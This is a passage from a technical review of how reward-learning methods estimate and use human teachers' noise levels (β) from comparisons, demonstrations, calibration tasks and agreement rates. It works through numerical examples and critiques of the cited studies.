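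Barnett and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated restaurant recommender whose reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. The simulation had 21 teachers with known β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the system drew two random restaurants and asked the teacher whose answer should most reduce its expected error. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than asking the teacher with the highest β, asking a random teacher or always asking the teacher with β = 1. As their analysis predicts, the system began with reliable teachers and moved to noisier ones as it became more certain.

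The best noise level for a teacher depends on how much the options differ in true reward. In this simulation, two random restaurants typically differed by about 30. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 is wrong in only about 1 in 400 comparisons, and a teacher with β = 4 is almost never wrong. The test therefore favoured noisier teachers more than a test with smaller gaps would have.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative, and infer that law questions should not go only to lawyers. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common in law or any other field. At each step, their method uses the β values and its current estimate of the reward to pick the combination of question and teacher that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all the reward weights.

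They compared this method with versions that chose only the questions, only the teachers, or neither. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, they measured the error in the learned reward weights. On PRISM, they had each system use its learned reward to pick one of two to four existing answers to a question, then averaged the human scores of its picks.

| What the system chose | Error in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
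|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and teachers | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, where the system was given every β, choosing questions helped more than choosing teachers, and choosing both helped most. The gains on PRISM were about one point or less, and choosing only teachers did slightly worse than choosing at random with batches of 100. Estimated β values for broad groups may be too rough to guide the choice well, although the small number of answers per question also limits how much any method can improve results.

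Freedman and colleagues also let the agent decide whether to ask a teacher at all. Their framework, the hidden utility bandit, extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In their version, the agent at each step either takes an option, earning a reward it never sees, or pays a teacher to compare two random items. The teachers all share the same reward but differ in their β values and prices, both of which the agent knows.

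Their main example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The system is not given these values or the mix of papers at each conference.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

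Knowing how the three kinds of paper rank is not enough to choose a conference. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the ranking would stay the same, but ICML would be better than ICLR. The better conference changes at a value of about 6.3. The system can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The only drawback of asking is that the student does not read a paper that day.

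Freedman and colleagues note that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, who almost never errs. This is correct in principle, but the noisier professor's answers are so random that it would take about 40,000 comparisons to measure the gap between application and benchmark papers with a standard error of 1, far more than the 1,000 steps in each simulated run.

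Freedman and colleagues ran their planning algorithm 25 times on each of 20 such problems, with different paper values and conferences. The algorithm consistently earned more when it could choose which professor to ask than when it could choose only when to ask and got a random professor. With random professors, it recommended all the conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one. In the example above, recommending each conference equally often would earn 5.1 per paper, compared with 6.6 for always recommending ICLR.

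This gain is clear but easy to obtain with these teachers. Choosing professors at random sends two thirds of the questions to those whose answers are completely or almost completely random, so most of the benefit probably comes from avoiding them. Freedman and colleagues' system also beat simpler ones that gathered all their feedback at the start. That comparison is less informative, because the simpler systems learned the paper values only from the professor with β = 0.01, who in the example is right at most 52% of the time.

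In a second application, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and cost, and the options were vaccines. The planning algorithm identified the best vaccine with few tests. A system that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it paid for no tests, but it did not learn which vaccine to use afterwards.

Selecting teachers by their estimated β also has a social risk. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to question some groups less often and so leave out their perspectives. They suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and limiting how unevenly a system distributes its questions.

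### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

The same person can be reliable in one kind of feedback and unreliable in another. Someone who cannot steer a robot arm well may still recognise the better of two movements. Ghosal and colleagues study a robot that can request demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands. It picks the request with the highest expected information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to change its beliefs about the reward, on average. The robot uses the assumed β̂ both to predict how informative each request will be and to interpret the answer.

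Ghosal and colleagues found that the most useful kind of feedback depends on β, even when β is the same for all kinds. Comparisons are more informative at low values of β, and demonstrations at higher ones. For example, suppose a robot has 20 possible behaviours, and four of them are candidates for the one the teacher wants. The desired behaviour is worth 1 and all the others 0. For a comparison, the robot shows the teacher two of the four candidates. The table gives the expected information from each kind of feedback in bits. Identifying the right candidate with certainty takes 2 bits.

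| β | One comparison | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.65 |

A noisy demonstrator usually produces one of the 16 irrelevant behaviours, which teaches the robot nothing. A comparison leaves those behaviours out, but it has only two possible answers, while a good demonstration can pick out the right candidate at once. Ghosal and colleagues object to the common recipe of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons, because with a poor demonstrator it starts with the less informative kind of feedback.

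The effect is larger when β differs between kinds of feedback. If a teacher has β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands, a default of β̂ = 1 is right for stop commands, too high for demonstrations and too low for comparisons. To separate the harm of choosing the wrong kind of feedback from the harm of misreading the answers, consider a robot that can ask for demonstrations or comparisons and has only the four candidate behaviours and no irrelevant ones.

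When the robot uses β̂ = 1 for both demonstrations and comparisons, it estimates that a demonstration will provide 0.17 bits of information and a comparison 0.08, so it asks for demonstrations. A demonstration from this teacher actually provides 0.0014 bits and a comparison 0.50, about 350 times as much.

Misreading the answers also makes the robot too confident or not confident enough about what the teacher wants. If five demonstrations show behaviour A three times and B and C once each, the robot with β̂ = 1 becomes 76% sure that the teacher wants A. With the correct value of 0.1, it would be only 30% sure, little more than the 25% it started with. A robot that chose comparisons but still read them with β̂ = 1 would be underconfident instead. If the teacher preferred A to each of the other three candidates, the robot would still correctly pick A, but it would be only 66% sure when it should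 be almost certain.

Choosing questions badly is the more serious error in this example and the harder one to fix. A developer who later finds a better estimate of β can reinterpret the stored answers, but cannot recover information from questions the robot never asked.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, errors in β during selection hardly harmed the policy, but all the feedback consisted of comparisons. Here, the default overestimates one kind of feedback and underestimates another, which makes the less useful kind appear more useful. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a robot's success in choosing between kinds of feedback depends strongly on an accurate estimate of β.

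## Measuring the noise level with known answers or shared comparisons

We can estimate only the product of β and the reward gap from a teacher's choices, so estimating β alone requires learning the gap from another source. The most direct way is to set the gap by telling the teacher what to value, then count the mistakes.

### Calibration tasks

Ghosal and colleagues show a person a calibration reward r′, which the system also knows, and ask for feedback as if the person wanted to maximise it. That leaves β as the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula. The estimate β̂ is the value of β that makes the person's choices most probable, which means that it maximises

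Σ [β × r′(choice) − ln Σ exp(β × r′(option))],

where the outer sum runs over the questions and the inner one over the options in each question. Suppose a person answers 20 comparisons in which one path always earns 1 point more than the other, and picks the better path 16 times. The estimate is ln(16/4), or about 1.4. If the paths had differed by 10 points, the same answers would give 0.14, because β̂ is measured per point of the calibration reward.

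In Ghosal and colleagues' protocol, the person gives feedback five times for each of four randomly chosen rewards. The system fits β̂ to these 20 responses and uses it to interpret later feedback about an unknown reward. With simulated Boltzmann teachers, the mean error in β̂ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stop commands.

Ghosal and colleagues call the procedure highly accurate, but the error they report for comparisons is lower than 20 answers can normally achieve. By the usual large-sample formula, n comparisons give β̂ a standard error of at least 1.5β/√n, even if the reward gap in every comparison is ideal for estimating that teacher's β. For 20 comparisons and β = 1, that is 0.34, which corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.27. They do not say which values of β they averaged over. The reported error may be low because their simulated teachers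 had very low βs, or because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Demonstrations can give more precise estimates because each one contains many moves, and every move is a choice.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58, using the coloured grid from their simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned 250 points. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

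For each reward in turn, the system estimated β from a person's feedback on the other four, then used that estimate to infer the held-out reward from the person's feedback, for a total of 35 trials. Compared with a default of β̂ = 1, the fitted value gave better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). If the tests treated all 35 trials as independent, these p-values are too small, because each person contributed five trials that shared most of their calibration data.

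### Does calibration carry over?

Calibration assumes that people can adopt a reward they are given. The nearly perfect comparisons show that these participants could, but their task was close to arithmetic, since they could multiply the steps on each colour by its points and add the results. An annotator would find it harder to judge answers by an unfamiliar definition of helpfulness. Someone who misunderstood the definition would look noisy even if they applied their own version with perfect consistency.

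The method also assumes that a person's noise level is the same in the calibration task and in the real one. The user study tests this only in part. It shows that a β̂ measured on some displayed rewards helps with a fifth reward that was also displayed, in the same session and with the same controls. People expressing their own preferences don't have to do arithmetic, which removes one source of error, but they may not have a settled view, so their noise level could be higher or lower than in the calibration task.

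The estimate may not carry over even from one displayed reward to another. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the best-fitting β̂ varied considerably between rewards for teachers who misjudged how likely good outcomes were, but stayed almost constant for short-sighted teachers.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how to obtain β in practice, since their experiments assume that a designer can "incept" a reward into someone's head. They cite a driving simulator in which this kind of calibration worked well. Where such calibration doesn't work, they suggest using feedback about an unknown reward to estimate β and the reward together.

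### Questions with known answers

Annotation projects often check raters by mixing in questions whose answers the organisers already know. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on whether AI judges favour their own outputs, removed human raters from the task if they repeatedly failed such attention checks. It also compared the ratings with those of a more experienced team on 210 answers, and found an average accuracy of 91%.

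Knowing the right answer is less useful than knowing the reward, because the developer still doesn't know how much better the right answer is. If those 210 items had been comparisons with equal gaps, 91% accuracy would determine only the product βΔ, which would be about 2.3.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a way to supply the missing gaps. In one version of their model, each annotator has a β between 0 and 1 that multiplies the gap in ideal reward between two responses, and the company estimates β by maximum likelihood from "golden questions". In practice, they pick the questions on which an existing reward model is most certain. If that reward model also supplied the gaps, its scores would already be in units of its own teachers' noise. An estimate of 0.5 would then mean that the annotator's β is half that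 of those teachers, and would not give the annotator's β on an independent scale.

Their theory implies that golden questions should have answers that are certain and should look like ordinary questions. They tested this with 90 workers on the platform Prolific, using either realistic golden questions or explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each type of check, they compared workers who passed every check with workers who failed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on ordinary questions differed more when the checks were realistic, so those checks identified good annotators better.

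Questions with obvious answers are useful for catching people who don't read them and for measuring how often someone answers at random. A teacher who answers at random 20% of the time gets 10% of even the easiest questions wrong. But these questions are little help in estimating β. At βΔ = 6, a Boltzmann teacher errs about once in 400 questions and has a 78% chance of answering 100 without a mistake. A teacher with a higher β would have an even better chance, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes the two.

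Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings were more consistent when the right rating was known. When the two answers were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were the maximum and none was below 4. On ordinary pairs, two annotators' ratings of overall similarity differed by more than one point about 22% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise report that people who pass attention checks still give inconsistent ratings.

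Tests can also change the noise level they measure. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' model, annotators earn a bonus for passing. As the number of golden questions grows, they reduce their effort towards the minimum that still passes. The β that the company measures then depends on the passing mark it set.

### Comparing teachers on the same pair

Freedman and colleagues avoid the need for a known gap by estimating only how the teachers' βs compare. A teacher who picks the better of two items with probability P has log-odds of βΔ. If two teachers share the same reward and judge the same pair, Δ is the same for both and cancels:

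ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) ÷ ln(P₂/(1 − P₂)) = β₁Δ/(β₂Δ) = β₁/β₂.

Their Theorem 6.1 states the result for one teacher at a time. The proof rescales the rewards so that the worse item is worth 0 and the better one 1, which leaves every choice probability unchanged if β is rescaled to match. The teacher's log-odds of choosing the better item then equal the rescaled β, which is the original β times the reward gap Δ between the two items. Estimates for all teachers who judge the same pair are therefore in the same unit, and if Δ is known, dividing by it recovers each teacher's original β.

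Suppose the experts and novices from the previous section compare two answers with a gap of 1. The experts pick the better answer 88.1% of the time and the novices 62.2%, so their log-odds are 2.0 and 0.5 and the ratio of their βs is 4. This ratio is enough to correct the reversed ranking in that section, where novices preferred A to C with log-odds of 1 and experts preferred B to C with log-odds of 3. A system that assigns the novices β̂ = 1 and the experts β̂ = 4 learns that A leads C by 1 and B leads C by 0.75. These leads are in the right order and in the same proportion as the true leads of 2 and 1.5.

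The ratio is hard to measure precisely. With 100 answers from each group, the standard errors of the log-odds are about 0.31 for the experts and 0.21 for the novices. The novices' log-odds are therefore only about 2.4 standard errors above zero, and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to more than 20. With 1,000 answers from each group, the interval runs from about 3.1 to 5.4.

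A teacher who makes no mistakes in the sample gets an infinite estimate, because the formula divides by zero. With 100 answers, this happens about half the time to a teacher whose βΔ is 5. Statisticians often add half an answer to both the correct and incorrect counts, which gives an estimate of 5.3 for a perfect score. Adding a whole answer to each gives 4.6, so the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A very noisy teacher may, by chance, pick the worse item more often than the better one and get a negative β̂.

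One person can't give 100 independent answers to the same question, because they will remember their earlier ones. A developer can treat a group as one teacher, as in this example, or use many different pairs. But combining answers from different pairs before calculating the log-odds can badly distort the ratio. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 4. The experts are right 80% of the time overall and the novices 70%, which gives a ratio of 1.6 when the true ratio is 4. To avoid this, the developer needs a separate gap for each pair, and estimating those gaps is already part of fitting the reward.

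Using several pairs does let us test whether each teacher has a single β. If they do, the ratio is the same on every pair. The lawyer and nurse from the previous section would instead have a ratio of 4 on legal questions and 1/4 on medical ones.

### Two tests of the theorem

Freedman and colleagues simulated two teachers with βs of 0.01 and 1. They ran a system that acted at random for 1,000 steps, estimated both βs from the answers it collected, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they take as evidence that the procedure is accurate.

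The rescaling removes any error for the reliable teacher whenever that teacher gets the larger estimate, so almost all the error is in the estimate for the noisy teacher, whose β is 0.01. If the average covers only the noisy teacher, the typical error is √0.061, or about 0.25. If it covers both teachers, the noisy teacher's typical error is about 0.35. Both figures are at least 25 times the true value. An estimate of 0 every time would give a squared error of only 0.0001. The procedure can distinguish a nearly random teacher from an informative one, but it doesn't measure how noisy the nearly random one is.

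More careful scaling would not solve this, because a teacher with β = 0.01 provides so little evidence. In Freedman and colleagues' main example, the largest gap between two kinds of paper is 7, which gives this teacher log-odds of 0.07. After 1,000 answers about that pair, the standard error of the estimated log-odds would still be 0.063. A system that made a typical error and used β̂ = 0.26 would expect this teacher to be right about that pair 86% of the time, when the true figure is 52%.

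Freedman and colleagues used a known gap to fix the scale when they applied their method to COVID-19 tests. They treated each test as a judge that should prefer a healthy patient to an infected one, and took P from published studies of how often the test detects an infection. They assigned utilities to the two patients to get Δ, then used the theorem to calculate β. It was 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test.

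These values make sense only if Δ is 1, in which case the three tests are right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the utilities in the application range from 0.5 for a patient with a fever to 8 for one without symptoms. At that gap of 7.5, the survey would be right 94% of the time and the antigen test would be wrong only about once in 20,000 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues seem to have measured β in one unit and applied it to utilities in another, which would make the simulated tests far more reliable than real ones. Dividing each β by 7.5 gives consistent values of about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34 and leaves the ratios between the tests unchanged.

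P itself is also a problem because a test's detection rate describes only infected patients, while a comparison with a healthy patient also depends on how often the test gives false alarms.

### Inferring errors from agreement

If nobody knows the right answers, a developer can still count how often two answers to the same question agree. As before, two answers that are each wrong with probability e, independently of each other, disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e). For an agreement rate of a, this gives

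e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

If two answers agree 73% of the time, each is wrong about 16% of the time. The log-odds of a correct answer are then about 1.65, which again determines only the product βΔ.

The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If difficulty varies, 16% is the lowest average error rate that fits the data. The highest is 27%, which would occur if 54% of the questions were toss-ups and nobody made a mistake on the rest.

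With three teachers, agreement rates can also show how their noise levels compare, even without known answers. Suppose the first agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on 56%. If all three are better than chance and err independently on equally hard questions, the first must be right 90% of the time, the second 80% and the third 60%. Their βs are in the same ratio as their log-odds of being right, which is 5.4 to 3.4 to 1. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a related method to infer a table of error probabilities for each annotator from overlapping labels.

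### Published agreement figures

Two recent papers report agreement rates that fit this formula reasonably well. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Chance-corrected agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348).

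*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people agreed with their own earlier judgments. Participants chose between an answer from a chatbot that could use their personal history and one from a chatbot that could not. Ten of them repeated 75 judgments three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The table shows the error rates that these figures imply.

| Judgments | Agreement | Lowest average error rate | Highest average error rate | βΔ if all gaps are equal |
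|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, different experts | 71.4% | 17% | 29% | 1.6 |
| Chatbot answers, same person | 68.0% | 20% | 32% | 1.4 |
| – first rated "much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 26% | 1.7 |
| – first rated "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 41% | 0.9 |

In the last two rows, people were more consistent when they saw a larger difference, as the Boltzmann model predicts. But these rows are based on only 46 and 29 judgments, and the difference between them is about 1.4 standard errors. The error rates for chatbot answers may also be too high, because answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change.

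The paper on research reports treats the 71.4% as a "practical upper bound" on the accuracy of any model trained on its labels, which is too pessimistic. A model that always picked the better report would match an individual expert's label whenever the expert was right, which by the same calculation is between 71% and 83% of the time. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so its room for improvement could be up to three times as large as the paper's bound implies.

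The true limit depends on how much difficulty varies between pairs. This can't be measured with three labels per pair because, with two options, the share of unanimous verdicts from three experts is determined by how often any two of them agree. A fourth label would help, since all four experts would agree on 47% of pairs if every pair were equally hard, but on 50% if each pair were either a toss-up or obvious.

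The measured noise level also depends on how ties are treated. Leaving them out removes many close calls, so the same people look more reliable. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When both people picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68.

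Quality control can raise agreement without making raters more accurate. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models, up to five people rated each answer, but the dataset kept only the three ratings that agreed most. After this and other checks, agreement on helpfulness reached a weighted kappa of 0.706. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which used three to five annotators per pair from HelpSteer2, found only 0.389 for preferences between answers. The two figures measure somewhat different things, so selection may explain only part of the difference. But if five raters chose between two options at random, at least three of their labels would always match, and keeping three matching labels would produce perfect agreement.

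*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports an even higher weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 samples. This kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so two people who slightly prefer opposite answers lower it only a little, although one of their labels is wrong for training a reward model. The formula above cannot convert this figure or the one for HelpSteer2 into an error rate.

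### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between different people is also a poor guide to noise because they may want different things. Checking annotators against an expert has the same weakness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who considers a question properly with probability η and otherwise answers at random. Suppose the expert and an attentive annotator would each choose A 60% of the time on a close pair. They would agree 52% of the time, while an annotator who always guessed would agree with the expert 50% of the time.

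On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a company would have to check between 100 and 500 answers to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one with reasonable confidence. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the company can use the true preference probabilities. They also point out that a company able to pay experts for so many checks could hire them to do the annotation instead.

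They propose asking annotators some questions twice instead. If an attentive annotator's two answers differ with probability δ/2, the overall agreement rate is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. When δ is small, attentive annotators nearly always repeat their answer, even on pairs where other people would disagree, so the agreement rate measures attention well.

The repeated chatbot judgments suggest that δ is not always small. Agreement of 68% means that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. This could be because participants had stable preferences but answered 64% of the questions at random, or because they considered every question carefully and δ was 0.64. The repeated answers determine only the product, so we can't tell from them whether people were careless or were careful but undecided.

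## Estimating the reward and the noise level together

Calibration tasks and repeated questions both require extra judgments. A developer who has recorded which teacher made each comparison can instead fit the reward and every teacher's β to the same data. This shows how the teachers' βs compare, which is enough to avoid the distortions of a pooled fit, but the developer still has to assume the absolute level of β.

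### What comparisons alone can recover

Suppose m teachers who share the same reward compare pairs of n answers. Teacher u prefers answer i to answer j with log-odds β_u(r_i − r_j), so the unknowns are n rewards and m values of β. The zero point and scale of the rewards are arbitrary, so the comparisons can determine at most n + m − 2 numbers, namely the reward gaps in an arbitrary unit and each teacher's β relative to the others'. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper on joint estimation, therefore claims to recover only the ratios between trainers' rationality levels. With a single teacher there are no ratios to estimate, so joint fitting has no advantage over setting β̂ to 1.

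Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) found a related limit in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. A learner that cannot choose the questions can predict new choices efficiently, but for many data distributions it cannot recover the utility function's parameters without strong modelling assumptions, even if the teacher never errs. It can recover them if it is allowed to choose the questions.

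Estimating even the ratios between teachers' β values requires links between the teachers. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, only novices compared A with C, with log-odds of 1, and only experts compared B with C, with log-odds of 3. Let the novices' β be 1 and the experts' β be k. A's reward then exceeds C's by 1, and B's exceeds C's by 3/k. Every positive k fits both results perfectly, but B is the better answer if k is below 3 and A is better if k is above 3, so the joint fit cannot rank A and B.

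If the experts also compare A with C, they prefer A with log-odds of 4, which makes k = 4 and puts A ahead. The simplest way to link teachers is to have them judge the same pair, as the two-teacher ratio in the previous section required, but a chain of pairs also works. If the novices compare A with B and B with C, their log-odds of 0.25 and 0.75 add up to 1 for A over C. The experts' log-odds of 4 on that pair again give a ratio of 4.

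In language model data, two teachers rarely see the same answers. Their judgments are then linked through the reward model, under the assumption that a feature of an answer, such as its accuracy, is worth the same wherever it appears. That assumption may be the only link between a lawyer who judges only legal answers and a nurse who judges only medical ones.

Once the teachers are linked, one more condition fixes the unit of reward. A developer can set either one teacher's β or the average β to 1. This only chooses the units, provided that the chosen β or average is positive, meaning better than chance. Shen and colleagues instead require the reward's weights to be positive and sum to 1, which also rules out some rewards, such as those with a negative weight.

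A prior on the scale only makes some splits of the product βΔ more plausible than others. Suppose unlimited data show that one teacher's log-odds on a pair are exactly 2, and that ln β and ln Δ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess for both β and the gap Δ is then √2, or about 1.4, with a 95% interval for β from 0.35 to 5.7. More comparisons of that pair would never narrow the interval. Halving the prior standard deviation of ln β changes the best guesses to 1.15 for β and 1.74 for the gap, with the same data.

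### Models from crowdsourced ranking

Researchers who rank items from crowdworkers' comparisons have estimated reliability and item scores together for more than a decade. Crowd-BT, the 2013 method with a flip rate ε_u for each worker, uses the likelihood

P_u(A over B) = (1 − ε_u)σ(Δ) + ε_uσ(−Δ).

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead let the random errors in a random utility model be larger for some users than for others. With Gumbel errors this gives a Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each user,

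P_u(A over B) = σ(β_uΔ),

and with bell-curve errors it gives a similar formula based on the normal distribution.

As with the flipping teacher described earlier, the two models can be distinguished only by using pairs with different gaps. Jin and colleagues argue that separate βs are the more natural extension because they also cover rankings of three or more items. Crowd-BT needs no extra rule for the unit of reward because it assumes β = 1 for every choice before flipping, and the flip rate sets a ceiling on accuracy.

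Joint fitting gives careful teachers more influence. When two answers are nearly equal, a comparison by an expert with β = 2 carries 16 times as much information about the gap between them as one by a novice with β = 0.5. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that when annotators differ in precision, estimating each β gives strictly more efficient scores in large samples than fixing them all at 1. With only a few comparisons per annotator, errors in the estimated β values can outweigh the gain.

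Jin and colleagues make the scores sum to zero so that the model has a unique solution, but this fixes only the zero point, not the unit. Xie and colleagues suggest either that constraint or an average β of 1, but fully determining the scores requires both. Leaving the unit unfixed does not affect the ranking.

The sign of β can matter, however. Jin and colleagues let β be negative for adversarial users, who tend to prefer the worse item. Reversing every score and the sign of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot show whether adversaries are a minority or a majority of users without an assumption about which group to trust.

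### Noise or taste

Economists face the same problem when they study choices between products or journeys. They call β the scale of the choice model, and they call its variation between people scale heterogeneity. Their usual mixed logit model already gives each person different weights for attributes such as price and travel time. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, added a random scale for each person. In the simpler version of their model, person n's weight for attribute k is

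θ_nk = β_n(μ_k + d_nk),

where μ_k is the average taste, d_nk is the person's deviation from it, and the average β is 1.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose call such attempts to separate random scale from random taste misguided, because only the product θ can be estimated from choices. Suppose one traveller's estimated weights for time and cost are 1 and 2, and another's are 2 and 4. The second traveller may choose less randomly, or may care twice as much about both. A mixed logit model whose weights can correlate freely already allows for either case, since a change in β moves all the weights together. Hess and Rose attribute any improvement in fit from adding a random scale to a more flexible distribution of the product. In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) agree that mixed logit covers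 scale heterogeneity and describe the 2010 model as a restricted form of mixed logit.

The ranking models avoid the dispute by assuming that everyone shares the same scores, so any difference between people must be noise. If that assumption is false, the fit treats real disagreement as noise. Suppose most teachers give accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 each, while one teacher gives them weights of 3 and −1 because they like long answers. In half the questions, the two answers differ by one unit of accuracy, and in the other half, by one unit of brevity. This teacher picks the more accurate answer 95% of the time and the shorter one 27% of the time, so they agree with the majority's ranking 61% of the time overall. A joint fit gives them a β of 0.45, less than half that of a typical teacher, even though their preferences are strong and consistent.

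Hess and Rose exempt two kinds of model from their criticism. In the first, the scale depends on measured characteristics of the person or the choice, as in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. They warn that even these models' estimates can confuse scale with differences in taste that the model omits. In the second, a measurement besides the choices helps to determine the scale. Work on human feedback now uses both kinds.

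### Making β depend on who is judging

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, treat β as a function of context x, such as the teacher's age, education and familiarity with language models:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the context, and γ is a list of unknown weights. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of each answer, with unknown weights θ. If z is the difference between the features of A and B, the probability of choosing A is

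P = σ(β(x) × θ·z).

The loss is the usual one for yes-or-no outcomes, where y is 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 otherwise:

L(θ, γ) = −(1/n) Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)].

If γ is fixed, this is an ordinary logistic regression for θ, with each z multiplied by a known β. If θ is fixed, it is a logistic regression for γ. Each of these problems is convex, but the joint problem is not, because the formula multiplies the two unknowns. For example, the loss on a single correct choice is 0.693 when β and the gap are both 0, and 0.313 when both are 1. If the loss were convex, it would be at most the average, 0.503, when both are 0.5, but it is 0.576.

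Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate between the two:

1. Choose starting values for θ and γ and a step size for each.
2. Hold γ fixed and take one gradient step in θ. Each comparison pulls θ in proportion to (y − P) × β(x) × z, so a surprising choice by a reliable teacher has the most influence.
3. Hold the new θ fixed and take one gradient step in γ, in proportion to (y − P) × θ·z × ψ(x). If people with some characteristic choose the higher-scoring answer more often than predicted, its weight rises.
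4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of T rounds.

The gradients printed in the paper leave out ψ₀. This is presumably a slip, since the scale would be free again without it.

The convergence theorem says that, with enough data and small enough steps, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n:

‖θ_T − θ*‖² + ‖γ_T − γ*‖² ≤ ρᵀb² + C ln(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n).

The starred values are the true parameters, b describes how far the starting point may be from them, C is a constant, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power T. The first term is the error left by stopping after T rounds, and it shrinks geometrically as T grows. The second is the sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/n.

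The theorem requires both starting values to be close to the true values, which a developer does not know. Because the loss is not convex, the guarantee does not cover worse starting values. The theorem also requires weak coupling, meaning that changing θ must have little effect on the best choice of γ, and vice versa. If the coupling is strong, a higher β with smaller rewards fits the data almost as well as a lower β with larger rewards, and the alternating steps can drift among these combinations.

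Coupling also widens the confidence intervals. Let I_θθ be the information that the data would carry about θ if every β were known. With γ unknown too, the remaining information is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

Suppose θ and γ are scalars, with I_θθ = 4 and I_γγ = 1. If the cross term I_θγ is 1, the remaining information about θ is 3, and the interval for θ is 15% wider than it would be with β known. If the cross term is 1.8, the remaining information is only 0.76, and the interval is 2.3 times as wide as with β known. Fixing β at 1 gives narrower intervals because it leaves out the uncertainty about β.

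In simulations, the nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true value 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time at n = 200, 400 and 600. Coverage for the reward of individual answers was slightly too low at n = 200, between 91.7% and 94.3%, and about 95% at n = 600. The intervals were wide, however. Their average length fell from 2.55 to 1.26 as n increased, while the true parameters were all between 0.25 and 0.5.

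These simulations also show how much the baseline ψ₀ contributes. Liu, Lu and Sun drew x from a bell curve centred on zero and set β = x + x³/2 + x²/3, which always has the same sign as x. Half the simulated teachers therefore tended to prefer the worse answer. The algorithm could identify which half only because it was given the coefficient of x, which was 1.

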